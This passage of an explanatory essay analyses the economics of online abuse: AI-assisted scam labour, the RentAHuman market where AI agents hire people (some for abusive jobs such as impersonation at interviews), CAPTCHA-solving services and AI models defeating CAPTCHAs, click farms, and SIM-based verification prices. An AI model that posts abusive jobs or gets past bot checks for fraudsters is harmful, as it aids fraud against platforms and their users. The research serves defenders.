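AI can also make a worker faster. In the last section, the $50 fraud took half an hour an attempt and could pay at most $1.20 an hour. If software drafts the replies and cuts the time to ten minutes, the same fraud can pay up to $3.60 an hour, enough to attract people with better legal jobs. Musser cites smaller gains from lawful work. Call-centre staff became 14% more efficient, which would raise the maximum to $1.37. Professionals took 37% less time over various tasks, which would raise it to $1.90, just short of what the average Filipino employee earned.

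When workers become faster, a fraud operation may end up with more of them or fewer. If it has more potential victims than its staff can handle, each extra worker brings in more money than before, and the operation may hire. Low wages still matter in that case, because labor remains a large part of the cost. If victims are scarce, the operation needs fewer workers.

The third possibility is that AI makes it profitable to attempt a fraud that nobody was running. The $20 fraud in the last section could pay only 36 cents an hour, too little to attract suitable workers. A model that held the conversation for 5 cents would leave a profit of 13 cents an attempt. Nobody loses a job in this case, so whether the fraud appears depends mainly on the break-even condition, not on how the model's cost compares with a worker's wage. Neither police raids on call centres nor reported losses would reveal much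 of this growth.

### When software hires people

Some tasks have no threshold wage, because no machine can do them at any price. These tasks may need a body, a legal identity or an account in a real person's name. Cheaper AI can increase the demand for low-paid workers to do them.

Suppose a model handles the conversation in the $50 fraud for 5 cents, and other expenses stay at 10 cents an attempt. That leaves 55 cents of the expected takings from each attempt to pay for human work. If every attempt takes a person five minutes, the fraudster can pay up to $6.60 an hour. If a person is needed only when a victim pays, which happens once in 50 attempts, the fraudster can pay up to $27.50 for the work on each paying victim. Further cuts in the model's price would leave slightly more for the worker.

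RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) post jobs and pay people to do them. By December it advertised more than 787,000 profiles, which together listed over 100 countries. It suggests lawful jobs, such as collecting a package or inspecting a shopfront.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs that were publicly visible about two weeks after the first postings. Of these, 99, or about a third, came through software connections. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which would be hard to do by hand. The one-third share does not measure how often an AI decided to hire someone, because a person could have written the jobs and used a program to submit them. It also leaves out any software that posted through the ordinary website.

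The median pay was $25 a worker, which is more than the average Filipino employee earned in a day in 2023. Most jobs were not abusive, but the researchers found some that were, with pay ranging from $1 for following a social media account to $60 an hour for standing in for someone else at job interviews. They compare the marketplace to CAPTCHA-solving services, which already sell human work to software, but these workers can also act in the physical world. Workers could not tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled nearly every poster as human.

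So far this is weak evidence of a real market for such labour. Fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer had been filled, and a typical job drew 29 applications. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did the task and sent proof, but never got a reply or payment. At most about one application in a hundred led to a place. At those odds, applying for a $25 job would be worth at most about 25 cents, before counting the applicant's time. In October, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) still described the marketplace's success as symbolic.

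If demand grows, pay will probably depend on whether the worker has to be in a particular place. More than nine in ten of the jobs allowed remote work. With so many people applying, pay for these jobs should fall towards what the poorest people who can do them could earn elsewhere. But one agent requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, and a job like that has to pay enough to attract someone already there.

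## What a solved CAPTCHA costs

Someone who wants to open thousands of accounts has to get past thousands of CAPTCHAs, tests such as retyping distorted letters or picking out the photographs that show a bus. Services have sold correct answers in bulk since the late 2000s. An answer is worth the same wherever the solver lives, and almost anyone with a computer can learn the job in minutes. The trade therefore shows unusually clearly how work moves to lower-wage countries, and when software becomes cheap enough to take it over.

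### The market in 2010

For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight CAPTCHA-solving services, signed up as workers on two of the job sites that supply them, and interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr E.

A CAPTCHA-solving service has one website for customers and another for workers. The customer's software sends the service a CAPTCHA, a worker types the answer, and the service sends it back. In one case researchers traced, the customer paid $2 per thousand answers and the worker earned $1. Mr E said that half of his revenue was profit and about a tenth went on servers and bandwidth. The rest paid his workers and the software makers who sent him customers. He had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them accounted for 75% of the traffic.

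Two of the eight services charged $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, one charged $2, four charged between $5 and $6.60, and one charged $20. In the comparison, each service received a CAPTCHA every five minutes for up to 133 days, drawn from 26 kinds used on popular websites. The median answer took 14 seconds. Seven services got 86–89% right, and the other got 80%. Paying more brought little benefit, since the $20 service took a median of 9.4 seconds and one of the cheapest took 9.6.

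Some CAPTCHA-solving services kept their prices high through deals with the makers of bulk account-opening software, which sent every CAPTCHA to the partner service. In one case, an outside programmer wrote an add-on that used a cheaper service instead, cutting the customer's cost to less than a tenth. Two of the more expensive services closed during the study.

Workers' pay fell quickly. In 2007, employers advertised as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010, when some workers earned only $0.50. Over the same period, employers stopped advertising for workers in Eastern Europe and hired in Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. One job site told its workers that it was losing business to cheaper rivals, then cut its rate from $1 to $0.75. On the forums studied, far more people were looking for this work than offering it.

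Another job site published the earnings of its 100 best-paid workers, which averaged $106 a month in December 2009 and $47 after the site cut its bonuses. Motoyama and colleagues compare these earnings to the wages of low-income textile workers in Asia. Garment factory work was probably the best alternative for many solvers, so one might expect their pay to settle around this level.

### Where the solvers lived

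The services did not publish where their workers were, so the researchers designed tests to find out. Each test showed three number words, such as "uno", "dos" and "tres", and asked for the digits, with instructions in the same language. Someone who couldn't read the language would guess correctly about once in 500 attempts. The researchers made 222 of these tests in each of 21 languages and sent them to the six services still operating in January 2010.

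The solvers got only 39% of the English tests right, compared with nearly 90% of ordinary CAPTCHAs. Many could evidently copy Roman letters but not read English. They got about 35% right in Chinese, and one service got 69% of the simplified Chinese tests right but only 41% of the English ones. Other services had some solvers who could read Russian, Hindi, Tamil or Bengali.

As a control, the researchers included tests in Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*. The $20 service solved two of them, and it also succeeded in Korean, Greek and Arabic, where the other services failed completely. Either it hired all over the world or its workers had figured out how the tests were built. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of where its workers live than correct answers from the other services.

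A separate test asked solvers to enter the current time, with the instruction written in one of 14 languages. Most people retyped the instruction, but 1,583 of the 15,775 replies contained a time. Of those, 78% matched the time in China, 5.7% the time in India and 3% the time in Eastern Europe. China's true share of the workforce could be quite different, because the Philippines and Malaysia share its time zone and only people who understood the instruction could answer it. Still, the evidence from times is consistent with the evidence from languages, and Mr E said that he hired in China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam.

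### Why software lost to people

In 2010, software mostly couldn't compete with very low-paid human solvers, even though it cost almost nothing to run. Motoyama and colleagues tested a program written to solve reCAPTCHA, a widely used test that Google had bought in 2009. The program got 30% right on the 2008 version and 18% on the 2009 version, while people got 75–90%. Within about six weeks of the first public report of the program, reCAPTCHA changed again, and nobody updated the program.

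The researchers calculated how much use an automated solver would need to pay for itself. Suppose it costs $10,000 to build and gets 30% of its answers right, and that human workers charge $0.50 per thousand correct answers. The $10,000 would buy 20 million correct answers from people, and the program would have to attempt about 67 million tests to produce as many (the paper's figure is "over 65 million"). A website would probably notice long before then, because a flood of wrong answers is a good sign that someone is using software. Mr E had tried automated solvers and called them "a big waste of time".

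Falling pay for human solvers made software much harder to justify. At the 2007 rate of $10 per thousand, the same program would have paid for itself after a million correct answers, or 3.3 million attempts. Hiring in lower-wage countries raised that break-even point twentyfold in three years.

People were also easier to move to a new task. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced a test in which people had to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Within five weeks one of the services was selling answers for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. The service doesn't seem to have raised its workers' pay to match.

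Website owners were also rumoured to get free answers by offering visitors pornography in return for solving other sites' tests. Stefan Savage, a co-author of the 2010 study, dismissed the idea in the comments under a Krebs on Security article, *Virtual Sweatshops Defeat Bot-or-Not Tests* (2012). Low-paid workers solved the tests so cheaply that a million answers would fetch only about $1,000, whereas the owner could sell the same million visits for at least $2,000.

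### Prices since 2010

Customers still pay about what they paid then, even though websites have largely replaced distorted letters with picture puzzles and background checks on how a visitor behaves. *C-FRAME* (Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports prices of $1 to $4 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs in 2023, and *ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) gives the same range.

For 92 days, Nguyen and colleagues ran software that posed as workers on two job sites. They made every task it received fail so as not to help the customers. The software recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 websites. About 255,000 of them were for Twitter, mostly from people trying to open accounts in bulk. Others came from ticket touts trying to buy seats for a Taylor Swift concert in Brazil, people filing false claims in lawsuits, and people booking up visa appointments.

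*How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared four services that advertise human solvers with one that advertises only software. The table shows their prices per thousand answers.

| Kind of test | Four services with human solvers | Software-only service |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | $0.60–1.39 | $0.40 |
| Google's picture test (reCAPTCHA v2) | $0.95–2.99 | $0.80 |
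| Google's test without a puzzle (reCAPTCHA v3) | $1.00–2.99 | $0.80 |
| Picture selection (hCaptcha) | $1.79–2.99 | $0.60 |
| Sliding and matching puzzles (GeeTest) | $1.79–2.99 | $0.60 |
| Spatial puzzles (Arkose Labs) | $2.50–3.99 | $2.00 |

By 2023 the software service cost between 16% and 66% less than the cheapest human service. It was also the fastest on most tests and got over 80% of the answers right on most of them, but it failed every spatial puzzle, as did two of the human services. Jin and colleagues infer from the software service's speed, steadiness and price that it used no people, which is plausible but not certain.

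Human CAPTCHA-solving services stayed in business despite this, probably because switching to software saves a customer at most about $1.20 per thousand answers. That hardly matters to someone who makes several cents from each account.

The next table lists what the solvers themselves earned, assuming ten seconds a test (in line with Mr E's target of 10 to 12).

| Year | Pay per thousand | Pay per hour |
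|---|---|---|
| 2007 | up to $10 | $3.60 |
| Mid-2008 | $1.50 | $0.54 |
| Mid-2009 | $1.00 | $0.36 |
| 2010 | $0.50–0.75 | $0.18–0.27 |
| 2012 | $0.35–1.00 | $0.13–0.36 |
| 2023, distorted text | $0.26 | $0.09 |
| 2023, pictures | $1.00 | $0.36 |

The 2012 figures come from the Krebs article, which put a full day's earnings at between about $1 and $2.88, and the 2023 figures come from Jin and colleagues. The pay in the last row is probably too high, because services took 20 to 40 seconds to answer a picture test, which would put it at 9 to 18 cents an hour. Pay fell sharply while employers were moving to poorer countries and has changed much less since. In 2012 the workers were mostly in China, India, Pakistan and Vietnam. In 2023 one service's workforce shrank noticeably between 18:00 and midnight UTC, when it is night in South-East Asia.

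### What general AI models cost

The software in those price lists was presumably built to solve CAPTCHAs. Companies have since released general models that can look at a picture, read the instruction and answer, with no training on CAPTCHAs. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark of interactive tests, people got 93.3% right and every model scored far lower. Running one of the models through the full set cost $66.40.

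*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of solving a CAPTCHA. Seven models were given 378 tests of 18 kinds, and GPT-5 did best, getting about 60% right at the first attempt. For tests that mainly involve recognition, such as picking out an animal, GPT-5's expected cost was under 10 cents per correct answer. For six kinds it was 10 to 100 times as much, mostly because the model kept getting them wrong.

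| Kind of test | GPT-5 correct at first attempt | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the tiles that contain an object | 30% | 3.3 |
| Click the largest region | 20% | 5 |
| Place a dot at the end of a path | 15% | 6.7 |
| Click icons in a given order | 10% | 10 |
| Add up dice | 0% | no successes |
| Rotate an object to match another | 0% | no successes |

Wang and colleagues describe the cost of solving the easy kinds of CAPTCHA with AI as human-like, but their benchmark for human solvers is 0.5 to 2 cents a test. Solving services charge $1 to $4 per thousand, or 0.1 to 0.4 cents each. At GPT-5's price of one cent per thousand output tokens, 0.2 cents covers a 200-token reply, with nothing left for processing the image. The paper's estimates also leave out the hidden reasoning that is billed for some models, so the true costs are higher.

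Later results from 2026 do not change the comparison. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists two AI systems built on commercial models at 2.4 cents and 3 to 13 cents a test. *Robot Visions* (2026) puts a commercial model at 8 to 55 cents for grids of separate photographs, where it got 95.5% right. For grids that cut one photograph into tiles, the model cost 12 to 66 cents and got 50.5% right, or 23 cents to $1.30 per correct answer.

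If a person takes ten seconds to solve a test, a model that costs 2.4 cents a test is cheaper than workers who earn more than $8.64 an hour. At 10 cents a test, that threshold wage rises to $36. The average American employee earned about $33 an hour in 2023, so a commercial model can undercut that employee at the lower price, but neither price undercuts a solver who earns 36 cents an hour. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, a 10-cent answer would cost 0.2 cents in about 18 months. At Epoch AI's slower rate for older abilities, that would take two and a half years.

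Models that run on the fraudster's own computer are a stronger competitor because they have no fee per use. In *Robot Visions*, free models got 58% of the separate-photograph grids right and 43.5% of the tiled ones, taking less than a second for each. Online, where a session can include more than one puzzle, they passed 92.6% of sessions in an average of 81 seconds. A computer running one session at a time would pass nearly 1,000 a day, about a third of what a person can do in eight hours at ten seconds a test. A human service would charge $1 to $4 for that many. Since the models need less than a second per grid, one computer could probably run many sessions at once.

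General models also weaken the 2010 argument against software. Suppose adapting a free model costs $1,000 instead of $10,000, and the model solves 58% of CAPTCHAs. Compared with labour at $0.50 per thousand solved, it would pay for itself after about 3.4 million attempts, one-twentieth of the earlier figure. The model may also keep working when a website changes its test, which used to make specialised solvers worthless.

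At current prices, software that runs locally is the cheapest way to solve distorted text and ordinary picture tests. Hired workers are cheaper for tests that need precise clicking or counting, and probably for anything new. Commercial models are the most expensive option for almost everything, although a fraudster who already has an AI agent working on a task worth a dollar may not bother to save 10 cents on a CAPTCHA.

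Fewer kinds of CAPTCHA are now hard for AI models. In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark from June, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average success rate across ten kinds of interactive test. It still made some mistakes when clicking icons in order or rearranging a board, and most of the other models were much less reliable.

### What honest users pay

A picture test takes about ten seconds for both a website's customer and a hired solver. Those ten seconds are worth 8.3 cents to someone who earns $30 an hour. A hired solver paid $0.50 per thousand tests earns 0.05 cents for the same time, less than a hundredth as much. Buyers pay the solving service 0.1 to 0.4 cents per test.

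The total burden on users is large but hard to measure. For *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik added reCAPTCHA v2 to a university department's account page and timed more than 3,600 people. Picture tests averaged 10.4 seconds, but most people only had to tick a box, so the overall average was 3.5 seconds. From this and older data, they estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009, worth $6.1 billion at about the US minimum wage. The estimate assumes a constant 100 million tests a day, a figure from 2010, and includes the time of hired solvers. About 60% of the hours come from the older distorted-text version.

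Some people give up rather than solve a CAPTCHA. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, found CAPTCHAs on 120 of 200 popular websites and paid 1,400 people to solve some. Depending on the pay and set-up, between 18% and 45% of participants who began the task quit after seeing the first CAPTCHA. Those who thought they were testing account creation were more than twice as likely to quit as those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. Shoppers who want to buy something may well be more patient than paid participants, but losing even a few per cent of customers this way would matter to a shop. Paul and colleagues add that people with poor sight often can't complete picture tests.

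### Is the friction worth it?

Defenders of CAPTCHAs usually argue that they make abuse more expensive, even if they don't prevent it. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA can't keep out someone willing to spend $1,000 on a million answers, but does keep out anyone whose business earns less than that. Using the Storm figures, they estimated that a new email account that cost a tenth of a cent to open had to send about 100 spam messages to recover that cost. If the provider shuts the account down sooner, the spammer loses money.

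Savage also described CAPTCHAs as a filter that removes abusers with inefficient businesses, so that a website can save its more expensive checks for fewer cases. Google was already doing something like this in 2010. It asked visitors for a texted code only after they had passed a CAPTCHA and done something suspicious, such as opening several accounts from one address.

The argument works for abuse that earns a fraction of a cent at a time, such as spam email and junk comments, but it hardly applies to fraud that takes money from people. In the earlier example based on Squire's furniture scam, each attempt cost 11.5 cents. Buying a CAPTCHA answer would add about 0.2 cents, or 2%, which is too little to deter a scammer.

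*Dazed & Confused* recommends scrapping reCAPTCHA v2, arguing that it has an immense cost and provides no security. That seems too strong, because the test can deter abuse that then never appears in the data. Suppose a website has a million sign-ups, 1% of them fraudulent. If each test takes 3.5 seconds and honest users' time is worth $30 an hour, the test costs them about $29,000 in time, and it costs the fraudsters $20. If each junk account does 5 cents of damage, the test is worth having only if it deters another 580,000 such accounts. A popular website with no other defence might well attract that many, but one that already limits sign-ups in other ways probably wouldn't. Showing the test to one visitor in twenty would cut the cost to honest users to about $1,500, and many providers now try to show puzzles less often.

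Harder tests are less promising. Wang and colleagues changed an animal-picking test so that passing it required clicking on every visible eye. Several models that had got over 90% right fell to zero, and the best managed 23%. The researchers think people would find the new test easy, but they didn't try it on any. Hired solvers can also pass any test that honest users can, for a fraction of a cent. Making a test harder for machines can therefore only raise the price of a solution back to what human solvers charge.

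To raise the price further, a website would have to stop abusers from passing the test to someone else. *ThermoCAPTCHA* proposes using a thermal camera to detect a person's body heat and accepting an answer only from the device that produced it. The prototype recognised people correctly 96.7% of the time, and 50 volunteers found it quicker than reCAPTCHA. But few people own a thermal camera, so the system is a long way from replacing the tests websites use now.

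Cheap software therefore matters most for the least valuable kinds of abuse. When the price of an answer falls from 0.2 cents to almost nothing, a scammer saves very little, but the old price may have been a spammer's main cost of opening an account. Software can also run at any hour. In 2010 most of the services the researchers tested could handle no more than about 15 answers a second, and some turned customers away or charged more at busy times.

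## Fake accounts and bought engagement

Solving a CAPTCHA is one step in opening a fake account. Someone who wants to spam a website or make a fake shop look popular needs many accounts that post, follow and click. Employers have advertised the work of creating and running these accounts on ordinary job sites since the 2000s, so there is a long record of what it pays.

### Abuse work on a freelance site

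For *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues collected seven years of postings from Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and workers bid for them. The data cover 842,199 jobs and 815,709 users. The researchers read a random sample of 2,000 jobs and judged 29.2% of them abusive. The true share may be higher, because they couldn't tell what another 5.4% were for, and they counted jobs reserved for one named worker as legitimate since the postings gave few details.

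About a third of the abusive jobs asked for cheap articles written around set keywords to raise a website in search results. Others asked for new accounts, followers, bulk email, solved CAPTCHAs or repeated adverts on Craigslist, a classified advertising site. The researchers posted 15 jobs of their own to see what workers would charge.

| Job | Typical price bid |
|---|---|
| Phone-verified Craigslist account | $4.25 |
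| 500-word article | $3.00 |
| One Craigslist advert | $0.60 |
| Gmail or Facebook account | $0.07 |
| Facebook friend | $0.026 |
| Twitter follower | $0.02 |
| Hotmail account | $0.007 |

Craigslist accounts were expensive because the site began requiring a working phone number in 2008. Buyers offered $4 an account by the end of that year and $2 to $3 for most of 2010. Phone-verified Gmail accounts sold for only about 25 cents, so a phone check did not add the same cost on every site.

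Buyers and workers tended to live in different countries. Of the people offering abusive jobs, 41% gave their country as the United States, 12% India and 10% the United Kingdom. Of those bidding, 39% gave India, 12% the United States, 10% Bangladesh, 9% Pakistan and 7% the Philippines. India's share of bidders may be higher, because some buyers refused bids from India, which gave Indian workers a reason to lie about their country. But most people hiring CAPTCHA solvers were in Bangladesh and India, where they were putting together teams.

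Middlemen kept much of the money. One seller of email accounts paid freelancers $10 to $20 per thousand and charged $200 per thousand in an online shop. People who bid on at least one abusive job made 70–80% of their other bids on ordinary work. They could compare the two, so abusive jobs probably had to pay about as much as lawful ones that needed the same skills.

Buyers did not always get the followers they paid for. The researchers hired ten workers to find 1,000 followers each for a set of web pages, and asked for people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. One batch came entirely from Bangladesh. Some batches shared up to half their accounts, and only one worker seems to have delivered real people.

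### Click farms and microtasks

A click farm sells likes, follows, views or comments made by low-paid workers or racks of phones. Lindquist and Weltevrede (2024) call this market "engagement as a service" in *Authenticity Governance and the Market for Social Media Engagements*. Its customers include politicians and influencers, according to SSRC's *Negotiating Authenticity in the Market for Fake Followers on Social Media*. Earlier research summarised in *Illicit Economies of the Internet* suggests that most farms serving American platforms are in Indonesia, the Philippines, Bangladesh and India, and most buyers are in North America and Europe.

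Many of the same tasks go to people working alone at home. In *Serf and Turf*, Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2012) studied two Chinese sites where customers paid people to post adverts and praise. Most tasks paid 11 cents, and customers rejected nearly half of the work. About 70% of workers earned less than $1 in total, while the top 5% earned 80% of the money. The most active workers owned more accounts. On Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, the average worker ran about six accounts, and the top 1% ran at least 100 each.

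The researchers also bought some of this advertising for lawful businesses. They spent $45 promoting a $1,542 holiday in the Maldives and got 218 clicks, at about 21 cents each, compared with about 1 cent for an ordinary web advert. On the day the campaign started, two people bought 11 trips. The agency had sold four in the previous month. The researchers could not be certain that their adverts caused the sales, but even one sale would have paid for the campaign many times over.

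Policing Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known microtask site, may simply have moved spam tasks to other sites. About 41% of tasks on Mechanical Turk were spam in 2010. By October 2011 the share was 12%, while on four smaller American sites it was between 70% and 95%. The smaller sites were also easier for foreigners to join, because they paid through services that work in many countries. On one of them, Microworkers, 18% of workers were in Indonesia and 17% in Bangladesh.

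*A black market for upvotes and likes* (Héder, 2018) followed Microworkers for a year from February 2016. Promotion made up 89.7% of its 1.86 million tasks, and nearly nine in ten tasks paid between 5 and 20 cents. One customer bought 1,703 votes at 12 cents each in a contest whose prize was an expensive holiday. Another paid $3.30, including Microworkers' fee, for 30 comments on a forum where a post usually got about ten.

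*Bad Job*, a study by US Federal Trade Commission staff members Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino, tracked Microworkers and two smaller sites for a month in early 2020. The next table gives the average pay for several kinds of task. The last column divides pay by the time employers said a task would take.

| Task | Average pay | Minutes | Rough pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow or befriend an account | $0.13 | 8.9 | $0.88 |
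| Like or share a post | $0.16 | 8.3 | $1.16 |
| Search for a term and click a result | $0.20 | 6.5 | $1.85 |
| Open an account and hand it over | $0.80 | 11.9 | $4.03 |
| Write or rate reviews | $0.46 | 5.8 | $4.76 |

Across all completed tasks, workers earned about $1.05 an hour, roughly half the average wage in the Philippines in 2023. Their actual hourly earnings were lower, because they also spent time looking for tasks and doing work that employers rejected. The best-paid tasks require more than time, such as handing over an account login or posting a review from the worker's own profile.

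Bulk click farms pay workers far less. DigiLabour, a Brazilian research lab, found that some earn as little as $0.0012 a task. At one task every ten seconds, that comes to 43 cents an hour, about an eighth of Brazil's average wage. Workers respond by buying fake accounts and bots, so the human side of the trade is partly automated too.

In 2022, €10 bought about 10,000 likes, 200 comments or 90,000 views, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. Someone who clicked "like" every ten seconds and kept all the money would earn about 36 cents an hour, close to what CAPTCHA solvers get. Generating views at the same rate would earn them 4 cents an hour, so software probably produces nearly all views.

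### Is abuse cheapest where wages are lowest?

Many websites use SMS verification, texting new users a code that is meant to tie each account to a real phone. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these codes one at a time, each for a specific website and country.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms. Its researchers found 17 vendors and studied the ten with the most web traffic. At any time, the index takes its prices and the number of codes in stock from four of those ten. It averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors and platforms with more codes in stock. The next table comes from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) and covers the year to July 2025.

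| Country of the phone number | Average price per code | Price of 10,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

These prices do not follow wages. A British number costs about the same as a Russian or Indonesian one, although British wages are much higher. Japanese wages are lower than American ones, but a Japanese number costs 19 times as much.

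Wages matter little here because a code takes hardly any labour. If someone spends two minutes installing a SIM card that then receives 100 codes, the labour costs 1 cent a code at $30 an hour. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require buyers to show photo identification. If they are right, a government can raise the price of fake accounts without its citizens becoming richer. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, and the index should show whether the price of British numbers rises.

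A national law may only push buyers towards phone numbers from other countries. After Russia banned registering accounts on other people's behalf, vendors stopped selling Russian numbers, but those operating from Russia still sold foreign ones. Using a foreign number hardly inconveniences a buyer who wants Facebook or Instagram accounts, because few readers can tell where an account was opened.

On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can often see an account's phone number, so someone posing as a local needs a local one. The researchers found that the price of a verification code rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no such link for platforms like Facebook. They suspect that influence operations caused the rise, which fits the pattern, though fraudsters might also be busier around elections. At WhatsApp's average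 price of $1.02, the rise adds about $1,500 to the cost of 10,000 accounts, which is too little to deter anyone.

### What a list price leaves out

A code does not always produce an account. When the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time, and codes from another worked over 90%. Much of the difference came from the kind of phone number. Virtual numbers, which companies rent in bulk over the internet, are cheap, but platforms can often recognise and block them. A number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. At 26 cents a code with no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and 29 cents or less from the second.

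Averages also hide wide price differences between platforms. An American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, according to The Jerusalem Post. The same card can be used for both. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, says vendors recover the cost of a card by selling codes for the most popular apps, then profit from selling codes for the rest. The price for a less popular platform may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of the card.

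The index records asking prices rather than sale prices, and COTSI suspects that some vendors resell others' codes, which could make the same stock appear twice. Governments that run large operations often have their own equipment and never appear in the market. One vendor told The Jerusalem Post that it was a lawful business whose customers included software testers and people protecting their privacy, so some of the demand may be legitimate.

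Platforms can also remove an account soon after it opens. WhatsApp says it screens users by behaviour as well as phone number. When NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that works with NATO, bought fake engagement as a test in 2024, X removed half of the identified fake accounts, and most platforms struggled to remove fake accounts. If a buyer loses half of their accounts before they become useful, each remaining one costs twice as much.

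### Sharing one number between many accounts

Other errors make fake accounts look more expensive than they are. A website may reason that if a phone number costs $2, a thousand fake accounts cost at least $2,000. That is true only if every account needs its own number. If a number costs K, serves m accounts, and each account has other costs of c, then

cost per account = K ÷ m + c

Suppose that a phone number costs $2 (K) and each account costs another 5 cents (c). An account with its own number then costs $2.05. If 20 accounts share a number, each costs 15 cents, so a website that assumes one number per account overestimates the cost nearly 14-fold. Doubling the price of a number would cost an honest newcomer another $2 and the fraudster another 10 cents an account.

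Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, apply this reasoning to Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. A code cost 14 cents and a SIM card between 14 and 42 cents. More than half of abusive accounts used a number that served five or more accounts, so they assume five accounts per card. Other costs were about half a cent per account. Opening 60 accounts would have cost $8.74 with separate codes and between $2.02 and $5.38 with shared cards, so an estimate based on one code per account is 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. The cheapest phone-verified accounts on sale at the time cost 8.5 cents, less than the price of one code, which suggests that sellers were sharing numbers or had found something cheaper.

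Because the fraudster was buying 42-cent cards rather than codes, raising the price of a code by a cent would have cost only the honest user. Limiting each number to three accounts would have eliminated the fraudster's saving, since each account would then have cost 14 cents. The limit would not have changed the cost for someone who wanted one account, but it would have for a family sharing a phone.

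A limit on one website doesn't stop the same SIM card from being used on others. Dek says that one card can serve hundreds of platforms, and Maleki and colleagues leave this kind of sharing to future work. Some websites even let anyone use a set of phone numbers for free by publishing every text the numbers receive. In *Your Code is 0000*, Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023) collected 70.95 million texts sent to 17,141 such numbers over about a year, or more than 4,000 per number. Nearly 80% contained a login code or a single-use link. The verification price is zero on any platform that accepts these numbers, though platforms can block numbers that anyone can look up, and some of the people who use them only want privacy.

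### What AI changes

Language models have made accounts much cheaper to run. Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says one sophisticated bot can run a campaign through hundreds of accounts. The University of Cambridge also cites a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. At the average price of 10 cents for an X code, verifying all of them would have cost about $114.

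Before language models, writing a fake account's posts cost far more than the phone code used to verify the account. Suppose an account posts ten times a day for a month. At Musser's average of 44 cents for a post written by a person, the 300 posts cost $132, and a 26-cent American phone code adds about 0.2 percent. If a model writes them for a tenth of a cent each, the posts cost 30 cents, and the code makes up nearly half of the total.

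Verification may therefore deter more abuse now than it used to. Raising the price of a code from the American level to the Japanese one would add less than 4% to the cost of the account with a human writer. With a model as the writer, it would raise the cost more than ninefold, from 56 cents to $5.23. As with CAPTCHAs, the extra cost would hardly matter to a scammer trying to steal someone's savings, but it would matter to someone who needs 10,000 accounts to praise a product.

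AI has changed account creation much less. Software already did much of that work in 2010. *Dirty Jobs* reports buying 500 email accounts that year that had been created an average of 2.8 seconds apart. A model can fill in a form and pass many CAPTCHAs, but it still needs a phone number that the platform will accept, and somebody has to buy the SIM card.

Workers' pay will probably shift in the same direction. In Héder's data, one customer paid 30 cents for three original YouTube comments and another paid 12 cents for three that the worker only had to paste. Writing the comments was therefore worth roughly 18 cents, and a model can now do that for almost nothing. The other 12 cents paid for a real person's account and a minute or two of their time. Some customers required Twitter accounts with at least 100 followers and a history of natural-looking posts, and paid up to 25 cents. Established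 accounts should keep some value as long as platforms trust them more than new ones.

### Lending an identity

If software can run an account as convincingly as a person can, a website might ask for evidence that each account belongs to a different human being. Schemes that provide this evidence are called proof of personhood. Unlike an ordinary identity check, they only need to establish that someone is a person who has not signed up before, not who that person is. One proposal is the pseudonym party, where everyone who wants a credential attends an event at the same time, so nobody can collect two.

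Such a scheme would stop one person from posing as many, but people could still sell or lend their credentials. The price of an account would then tend towards the lowest payment that any eligible person would accept for a credential, which depends on wages in a way that the price of a SIM card does not.

If getting a credential takes two hours, someone who earns $3 for an eight-hour day might do it for 75 cents. At the average Filipino wage it would cost about $4, and at the average American wage about $66. A fraudster would also have to pay for recruitment and perhaps transport. Even so, the cheapest credential could cost less than a Japanese phone number does now. If one credential opened accounts on ten websites, the 75 cents would come to 7.5 cents an account.

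The estimate leaves out what the lender gives up. Someone who never uses the websites involved loses little by lending a credential, but someone who needs it for banking or public benefits would want much more money. A credential with many everyday uses should therefore be more expensive to borrow. Recruitment also gets harder with scale, because a fraudster who wants a million accounts on one website has to find a million people, and the last of them will presumably ask for more than the first.

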